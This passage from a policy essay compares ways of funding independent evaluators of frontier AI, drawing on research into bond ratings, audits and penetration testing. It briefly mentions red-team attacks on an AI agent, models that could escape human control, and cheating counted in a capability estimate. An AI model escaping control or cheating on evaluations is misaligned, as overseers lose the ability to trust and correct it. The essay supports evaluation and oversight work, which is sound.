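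*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared S&P's and Moody's ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower while investors paid it, but rose to match Moody's after it began charging issuers. A general improvement in the bond market can't explain the change, because both agencies rated the same bonds.

Jiang and colleagues examined bonds issued between 1971 and 1978 and found that S&P's ratings rose by an average of about a fifth of a rating category after it began charging issuers. The better ratings reduced the interest rate on the bonds by about a tenth of a percentage point, saving issuers an average of $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. Ratings rose only for bonds that were likely to bring S&P higher fees or whose weaker credit gave the issuer more reason to want a generous rating, as we would expect if S&P was responding to its new customers.

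But a higher rating may be just as accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) looks at the same changes at Moody's and S&P and reaches a more favourable conclusion. Companies that received more optimistic ratings from issuer-paid agencies tended to be more profitable later. These agencies also became better at predicting defaults, and predicted them earlier, relative to investor-paid agencies. A possible reason is that companies share more private information with agencies they hire, so S&P may have raised some ratings because it had learned good news about the companies.

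Both studies found that ratings were higher when issuers paid, but they disagree about whether the increases were deserved. Ratings rose for the bonds with the most serious conflicts of interest. Private information may also have been most useful for those bonds, since outsiders find it harder to judge a weak company than a strong one. AI developers can similarly offer evaluators private information in exchange for some of their independence. METR learned how close Anthropic's research was to doubling in speed only because Anthropic let it see private data, so an evaluator that insisted on complete distance from developers might be more independent but less accurate.

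Evidence on long relationships is less favourable to agencies. *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?* (Mählmann, 2011) found that companies that had been with an agency for longer had better ratings than otherwise similar companies but did not default less often. The benefit was larger for companies with more reason to pressure the agency or manipulate the information they gave it. Investors seem to have noticed, because they paid less for these companies' bonds. The study was observational, but it suggests that over years of working together, a company can learn how to get a good rating while the agency learns about the company.

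Research described in a Review of Finance article found a similar pattern across types of debt. Rating agencies gave their most optimistic ratings to whichever type brought in the most revenue. In 2005, complex products such as mortgage-backed securities earned them 2.5 times as much as corporate bonds, but by 2009 corporate bonds earned them more.

Making the users of a report pay for it doesn't necessarily remove the bias. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, a rating agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds that offered higher returns. Regulators require some investors to hold more capital against poorly rated bonds, so those investors also benefit from a generous rating. Companies that need a certificate before they can buy an AI product might likewise prefer a lenient evaluator, even though they will use the product themselves.

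### Why investors still trust company-paid audits

Companies have long chosen and paid their own financial auditors, yet lenders and investors still rely on the audits. Lenders and investors have money at stake, so their trust is some evidence that an audit isn't worthless just because the inspected company pays for it.

Reputation is part of the explanation. A large audit firm that helps one client hide losses could lose its thousands of others. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's largest accounting firms, collapsed in 2002 after its failed audits of the energy company Enron became a scandal. Other firms saw that the danger was real, although it had not prevented Andersen's failures. Even in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues report some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more.

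Auditors also face lawsuits from investors who lose money because of false accounts. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002, inspects the largest audit firms every year. Its inspectors select some of a firm's audits and check whether the firm had enough evidence for its opinion. A deficiency means that the evidence was inadequate, though the company's accounts may still be correct.

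*Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) reports that inspectors found serious deficiencies in 26% of the audits they examined at the four largest firms in 2022 and 2023. The figure fell to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. We would expect this decline if inspection makes auditors more careful, but without a comparison group we can't show that inspection caused it.

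According to the article, the latest figure probably reflects weaker oversight. The previous trend would have led to a rate of about 14% to 17%, and the article puts the odds of so large a one-year drop by luck alone at 1 in 14,000. The board published no explanation for the improvement, although it had published a staff study about a smaller one the year before. In the meantime, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises the board, had replaced nearly all its members and cut its budget. Firms can also challenge draft findings in private, so the board may have removed some before publication. The article acknowledges that this is speculation about a confidential process.

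Whatever the explanation, the case shows a weakness in using public inspection to restrain auditors. The companies paid their auditors both before and after the change in leadership, so if the inspections did become more lenient, the payment system wasn't the cause. A government that rechecked the work of AI evaluators could face the same pressure.

### Customers who pay for bad news

Companies also pay outsiders to break into their computer systems. In a penetration test, a company hires specialists to attack its software or network and explain how they got in. In a bug bounty, it promises a reward to anyone who reports a genuine security flaw, and usually pays more for a serious one. Payment in a bug bounty depends on the result, but testers earn it by finding problems rather than overlooking them.

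Companies that pay for penetration tests have good reason to want the testers to find flaws. If testers miss a flaw, a criminal may use it to steal the company's data or shut down its business. If they find it, the company can usually fix it and then repeat the attack to check whether the fix worked. A tester that never found anything would soon look incompetent.

A company has less incentive to pay for a thorough test when it needs a clean report to show a customer or regulator. It may then exclude its most fragile systems or hire a firm known for quick, cheap work. Bug bounties pay nothing for a careful search that finds no flaw. If a researcher values a month of work at $15,000 and thinks there is a 5% chance of finding a serious flaw in that time, the reward would have to be at least $300,000 to make the search worthwhile. If nobody claims a smaller reward, the system may be secure, or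 the best researchers may have found better uses for their time.

Some AI red-teaming, such as CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent, is very similar to this work. A developer has the same reasons to pay for attacks on its own network or on the safeguards that protect users' data.

The comparison is weaker for dangers such as biological weapons, because most of the harm would fall on people other than the developer. It is weakest for judgements such as whether a model could escape human control, because an evaluator that thinks the risk is too high usually can't demonstrate the catastrophe.

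### How AI evaluation compares

| Market | Can someone measure the truth? | Is there a clear standard? | Repeat customers? | Liability for false reports | Who bears most of the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat pollution audits | Yes, within days | Yes, legal limits | Yes, yearly | Regulator can bar the auditor | People nearby |
| Bond ratings | Only later, from defaults | Partly, a scale of grades | Yes, large issuers | Historically limited | Investors |
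| New York vehicle tests | Mostly, from the car's computer | Yes, pass or fail | Yes, yearly | State can revoke the licence | People who breathe the air |
| Financial audits | Partly, since accounts include estimates | Yes, accounting rules | Yes, often for years | Lawsuits and regulatory penalties | Investors and lenders |
| Penetration tests | Yes, if an attack works | Partly, set by the agreed scope | Often | Mostly set by contract | The customer and its users |
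| Frontier AI evaluation | For jailbreaks, yes; for catastrophic risk, rarely | Mostly the developer's own thresholds | Yes, a handful of developers | Largely untested | Mostly the public |

AI evaluation most resembles pollution audits in who bears the harm, and bond ratings in how hard it is to check a judgement. AI evaluators lack much of what restrains financial auditors. An evaluator with a few dozen employees could never compensate the victims of a catastrophe, and the FRONTIER Act would protect licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over one.

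The lesson about letting customers choose their inspector probably applies best to AI. In New York, garages inspecting cars were more lenient where drivers could easily go elsewhere, even though nobody could bargain over the price. The pressure to be lenient could be greater in AI, because an evaluator that criticises a developer may lose one of only four or five possible customers, while a garage that fails a car risks losing one driver among hundreds. More evaluators would help with the workload, but the New York results suggest that new firms struggling to survive would be especially tempted to please developers.

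Back-checks would work for some AI tests. A developer can keep an exact copy of a model, so a second team could repeat a jailbreak more easily than an engineer in Gujarat can test a factory under typical conditions. Back-checks would work poorly for a measurement like METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, which depended heavily on how METR counted cheating. Two honest evaluators could report very different figures, and a bonus for matching the back-check would encourage evaluators to guess the other team's method.

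An honest measurement also needs a standard to be compared with. Gujarat's auditors used legal limits, whereas AI developers mostly set their own thresholds. The factories cleaned up mainly where they risked severe penalties, so better evaluations may do little for the public if developers can ignore them without penalty.

The 80% reduction in false reports does not carry over to AI evaluation. Many auditors in Gujarat invented readings and charged less than real ones would have cost to take, and there is no public evidence that frontier AI evaluators do anything similar. METR has published serious criticism of companies it depends on for access. Bias in AI evaluation is more likely to affect which risks an evaluator examines and how strongly it words its conclusions, and repeating its tests would not reveal either kind of bias.

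Randomly assigning evaluators would also be harder in AI. Gujarat had more than 30 audit firms that could all take the same kinds of measurements, but a specialist in biological weapons can't replace an expert on scheming. An AI evaluator may also need months to understand how a company trains and monitors its models. Duflo and colleagues expected this problem in other complex fields, such as financial auditing, and suggested assigning an auditor to the same client for more than a year.

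## Ways to pay evaluators without letting the developer choose them

A payment system for AI evaluators faces four problems. Developers may shop for a lenient evaluator. Evaluators may soften a report because they fear losing the client. A developer may refuse access to an evaluator it dislikes, whoever pays. And there may be too few skilled people to do the work. Taking control of payment away from the party being evaluated, as the Gujarat experiment did, helps with the first two problems but does much less for access and staffing.

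### Pooled funds and assigned evaluators

In the pooled fund described by Tech Policy Press, each leading company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a share that came to about $10 million to $50 million per company in 2025. An independent non-profit would run the fund, set the qualifications for evaluators, choose and pay them, and move them to another company after a fixed period. Because the non-profit would choose the evaluators, a developer could no longer reward a lenient one with another contract.

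A voluntary fund would still depend on its contributors. Suppose five companies pay a total of $150 million, with $50 million coming from the largest contributor. If that company left over a harsh report, the fund would lose a third of its income. A compulsory levy would remove that threat. The fund would also need a rule that contributors must give access to whichever evaluator it picks.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a new federal clearinghouse that would assign accredited auditors to audits. Developers that opted in would pay fees to support the group of auditors. The plan's weakness is that joining is voluntary, so a developer that wanted a lenient evaluator could stay out and hire its own, unless a law or its customers required an assigned one.

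In its June framework for governments, Anthropic (2026) recommends a law requiring large developers to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. Government money or a pooled fund would keep evaluators financially independent of any one developer. Government agencies could discourage evaluator shopping by rating evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning. Highly rated evaluators could then be randomly assigned to developers, "particularly in high-stakes cases". Developers could apparently still choose their evaluators in other cases.

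The framework is firmer about access and reporting. The evaluator would read the developer's unredacted risk report, test its most capable models and question the company. It would then publish a review, including its opinion of the redactions. Under one enforcement option, an agency could step in if the evaluator had too little time or access. The agency's possible remedies include banning the developer from deploying further models until it corrects the problem, which would give the developer a strong reason to grant access.

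Rating evaluators on their public reasoning could penalize them for a developer's redactions. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from METR's October assessment, so METR's published argument was thinner than the one it could have made. Raters would need to read the full reports.

### Government funding

Governments can test AI systems themselves or pay others to do it. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four ways of developing tests: a government leads the work, a government works with contractors, outside organisations develop tests with grants, or AI companies develop their own. When a government agency also runs the tests, it chooses what to examine, sends the results to the developer and other officials, and decides how much to publish. The developer can't switch to another evaluator, but it can decline to take part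 where testing is voluntary.

The main objection is political control. The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have constrained the independence and expertise of federal agencies, and that partisan influence on them has grown. It therefore wants the government to oversee private auditors. This would only partly help, because officials who control accreditation could still threaten an auditor that criticised a company they favoured.

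Splitting the power to appoint would make this harder. Under California's SB 813, the governor would have appointed most of the seven members of the new standards commission. After the advocacy group Encode asked for shared appointments, the bill's author agreed to let the Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee appoint one member each, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Brundage and colleagues suggest that several governments could appoint and remove the board members of a body that oversees auditors.

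### Philanthropy

When donors pay, the evaluator usually proposes the work, the developer decides whether to grant access, and the evaluator publishes what the access agreement allows. The developer has no fee to withdraw, but it can still choose its evaluators by granting access only to those it likes. A donor can also withdraw support, just as a paying client can.

Donors with similar views can also decide which risks get attention. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that encourages people to use evidence to do as much good as possible. Many of its members worry about catastrophic risks from AI. Evaluators that depend on such donors might neglect discrimination or fraud. They might also have a reason to overstate catastrophic risks, whereas we would expect developer funding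 to encourage evaluators to understate them.

Defenders can reply that evaluators publish work others can check, and that METR, for example, has several donors and a public contract. But donors who share an outlook provide less protection than the same number of donors with different outlooks. Mixing philanthropy with public or pooled money would help more.

### Insurers and customers

An insurer that covers a developer's losses has to pay if it underestimates the risk, so it has good reason to want an accurate evaluation. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues think funding by insurers deserves particular attention. The insurer could hire the evaluator and use the report to set the premium or refuse cover. Tech Policy Press recounts an old precedent from Germany, where a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865 and killed someone. More than 20 entrepreneurs then founded an association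 to inspect and insure boilers, and it became the first of the TÜV inspection organisations.

Insurers can cover a boiler explosion, but an AI catastrophe might be too large to insure. If a policy pays at most $500 million and a disaster costs $50 billion, the insurer bears 1% of the harm. Like the developer in the earlier example, it then has far less incentive than the public to prevent the disaster. Some insurers have also begun to exclude harm from AI altogether. Having insurers pay for evaluations seems better suited to frequent, limited losses such as data leaks.

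Business customers could pay for evaluations through a surcharge or a shared subscription, but each would prefer that the others paid, and those that only need a certificate might prefer an easy evaluation. Governments could refuse to buy unaudited models for hospitals or the military, though this would do little about models that developers use only internally.

### Developer payment with strict conflict rules

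Brundage and colleagues wanted progress towards alternatives to developer payment by the end of 2026, but did not recommend a particular model because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. Stan reported that the six companies in the White House accord agreed to hire their own auditors by the same date. While developers hire their own auditors, much depends on the rules about conflicts of interest.

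Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not define who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from stricter qualifications, but the accord does leave these points undefined, so a company could hire the firm that helped design its controls and still keep its promise.

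Brundage and colleagues would borrow several rules from other kinds of auditing:

- An audit firm keeps its auditing separate from any consulting.
- It publishes its financial and advisory ties.
- People who move between a developer and an auditor wait for a cooling-off period.
- A lead auditor holds no direct shares in the company under audit.
- The firm does not depend heavily on one client for its income.

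Other professions typically consider a firm too dependent on a client that provides 10% or 15% of its annual fees. Brundage and colleagues don't set a threshold for AI, but suggest that it may need to be higher because there are so few frontier developers. An evaluator that earned equal fees from the six companies in the accord, and had no other clients, would get 16.7% of its income from each, which is above both thresholds.

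A large consultancy would easily meet the limit but might have other reasons to please a developer. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, therefore adds that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with frontier AI companies. It also calls for funding that would continue even if the evaluator's findings were unflattering. The forum published the letter on 18 September, the day Anthropic announced its agreement with Accenture. Accenture appears to fail the condition on other business because of its product and consulting work with Claude.

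### What AEF-1 requires

The letter gives AEF-1 as an example of how to turn such conditions into a standard. AEF-1 is a set of minimum conditions for independent evaluations, published by an association of evaluators whose founding members include METR, SecureBio and Transluce. Under AEF-1, the developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and payment must not depend on the result. The evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. One item on its checklist is whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

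Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that this leaves large gaps. The question about employment covers only jobs that staff hold during the evaluation. METR could therefore correctly answer "No" even though someone who worked on its October assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job. METR disclosed the talks elsewhere in its report, but the checklist did not require it to count them. By comparison, the journal *PNAS* asks authors about interests from the previous 48 months.

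Another gap is evaluators' ties to a developer's competitors. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI as an assessor. If Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not by itself disqualify Goodfire. American heart specialists have a stricter rule for writing medical guidelines. An expert with ties to a competing product can join the discussion but can't vote on the related recommendations.

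AI evaluators could copy that rule without losing scarce expertise. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement, in which people who have recently left a developer could do narrow technical work under a lead auditor with no such ties. Better questions would also reveal pending job offers and donors' investments in AI companies. According to Bak-Coleman, AEF-1 lets donors keep those investments undisclosed. No questionnaire can remove an evaluator's fear that it will lose access to the next model if its report is harsh.

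### How the designs compare

| Design | Evaluator shopping | Fear of losing the client | Loss of access | Shortage of skilled staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund that assigns evaluators | Prevented if developers can't opt out | Low, unless a large contributor can leave | Remains unless developers must admit the evaluator | Steady income helps, but assignment needs several qualified teams |
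| Government testing | Little scope for it | Low, but political pressure replaces it | Remains where testing is voluntary | Government salaries make hiring harder |
| Philanthropy | Developer can choose whom to admit | Fear of losing a donor replaces it | Remains | Uncertain donations limit hiring |
| Insurer payment | Developer may look for an undemanding insurer | Insurer wants accuracy, up to the policy limit | Insurer can refuse cover | Insurers need the same few experts |
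| Customer payment | Customers may want an easy pass | Low if many customers share the cost | Large customers can refuse to buy | Customers need the same few experts |
| Developer payment with conflict rules | Remains | Lower with a limit on income from one client | Remains | Strict rules exclude some experts |

None of these designs would quickly fix the shortage of evaluators. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI. If each cost $500,000 a year, including computing and overheads, the $150 million fund in the earlier example could employ 300 of them, which is much of the existing field. Training as many again would take years. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academic researchers, who already have many of the technical skills.

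The shortage of qualified evaluators also weakens random assignment. Suppose ten teams are accredited, but only five understand biological weapons and three of those have recent ties to the developer. That leaves two teams to draw from, and the developer probably knows both.

### The case for hiring directly

Developers could reasonably object that they get more from an evaluator they have chosen. They can pick specialists who know their systems, share information with people they trust, and start fixing problems before anyone has written a report. Staff who don't know an assigned evaluator might tell it only what it asks for. The Frontier Model Forum describes its members as using outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves the decision with the developer.

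The documented cases give this objection only limited support. OpenAI fixed the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent within one business day, although it was not CAISI's client. But OpenAI had chosen to cooperate, and a developer forced to accept an evaluator might be less helpful.

Developers could still pay specialists such as Goodfire for private advice, while an assigned evaluator wrote the report that the public and regulators rely on. This would duplicate some work, and the two teams would compete for the same scarce experts.

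Assignment could also be too slow. If it took six weeks to choose an evaluator, check for conflicts of interest and arrange secure access, a developer that released a model every two months would spend most of its time waiting. Assigning an evaluator for two years at a time would avoid this because the team would already be in place when a model was ready. The fund would still have to rotate evaluators between terms.

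An official system could also make weak evaluations look authoritative. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than it protects people. A neutrally assigned auditor that checks only a narrow promise may give customers more confidence than one the developer hired, without learning any more about the danger. Neutrally assigned audits therefore still need a broad scope.

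### Measuring value when purchases stop being informative

When a developer is required to pay into a fund or buy an audit, the payment doesn't show whether the developer values the work. The fund's budget doesn't show this either, because it depends on the levy and on what the administrators think is useful. Joining a voluntary scheme would be some evidence that a developer values evaluation, because the developer gives up the chance to pick a lenient evaluator. An oversight body would have to record decisions to learn whether evaluations change them.

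The evaluator would keep a log of recommendations and responses, listing each recommendation with its urgency. The developer would accept or reject each one, give its reasons and set a date, and the evaluator would later confirm whether the developer had made the change. Brundage and colleagues want audit records to include companies' responses where appropriate. OpenAI's published replies to the gpt-oss reviewers came close to such a log.

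The share of recommendations a developer accepts can be misleading, because many may be trivial or already planned. To identify the ones already planned, the developer could submit a list of its planned changes before it sees the report. If it accepted 15 of 20 recommendations but had already planned nine of those 15, the evaluator could claim credit for at most six. The log should also show what each change required of the developer, since delaying a launch is a much bigger concession than adding a chart to a report.

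In a **back-check**, a second team would repeat a sample of the first team's tests, and the first team would not know in advance which ones. Brundage and colleagues suggest repeating whole audits with equivalent access and measuring how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. Back-checks suit jailbreaks better than judgements about loss of control, but if two teams disagreed about loss of control, readers would still learn not to rely heavily on either conclusion.

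Back-checks measure accuracy, not influence. Both matter, because a false alarm that delays a safe model also changes a decision.

Before testing starts, the developer could tell a regulator, in confidence, what it would do without the evaluation and after each possible result. Afterwards, it would record what it actually did. Brundage and colleagues recommend that evaluators register their questions, measurements and criteria for success before they see any results, and this proposal would extend that practice to the developer's decisions.

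The record of what the developer would have done without the evaluation is essential. In the earlier example, the test was valuable to society because clean results made a precaution unnecessary. That benefit would appear in a record that the developer had intended to pay for the precaution, but not in a list of delays and repairs.

Developers could game this too, by writing down a reckless plan before an evaluation and announcing a sensible one afterwards to make the evaluation look useful. The regulator could compare the first plan with budgets, engineering schedules and earlier releases, and penalise false statements. It could also publish only totals, such as how many evaluations changed a release date or a safeguard, so that developers would gain less from exaggerating an evaluation's effect on any one model.

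For lower-risk products, a fund could get stronger evidence by randomly assigning each one a thorough or a basic evaluation, then comparing the repairs and later incidents. There are too few frontier models for this, and a serious flaw that the basic evaluation missed could do too much harm.
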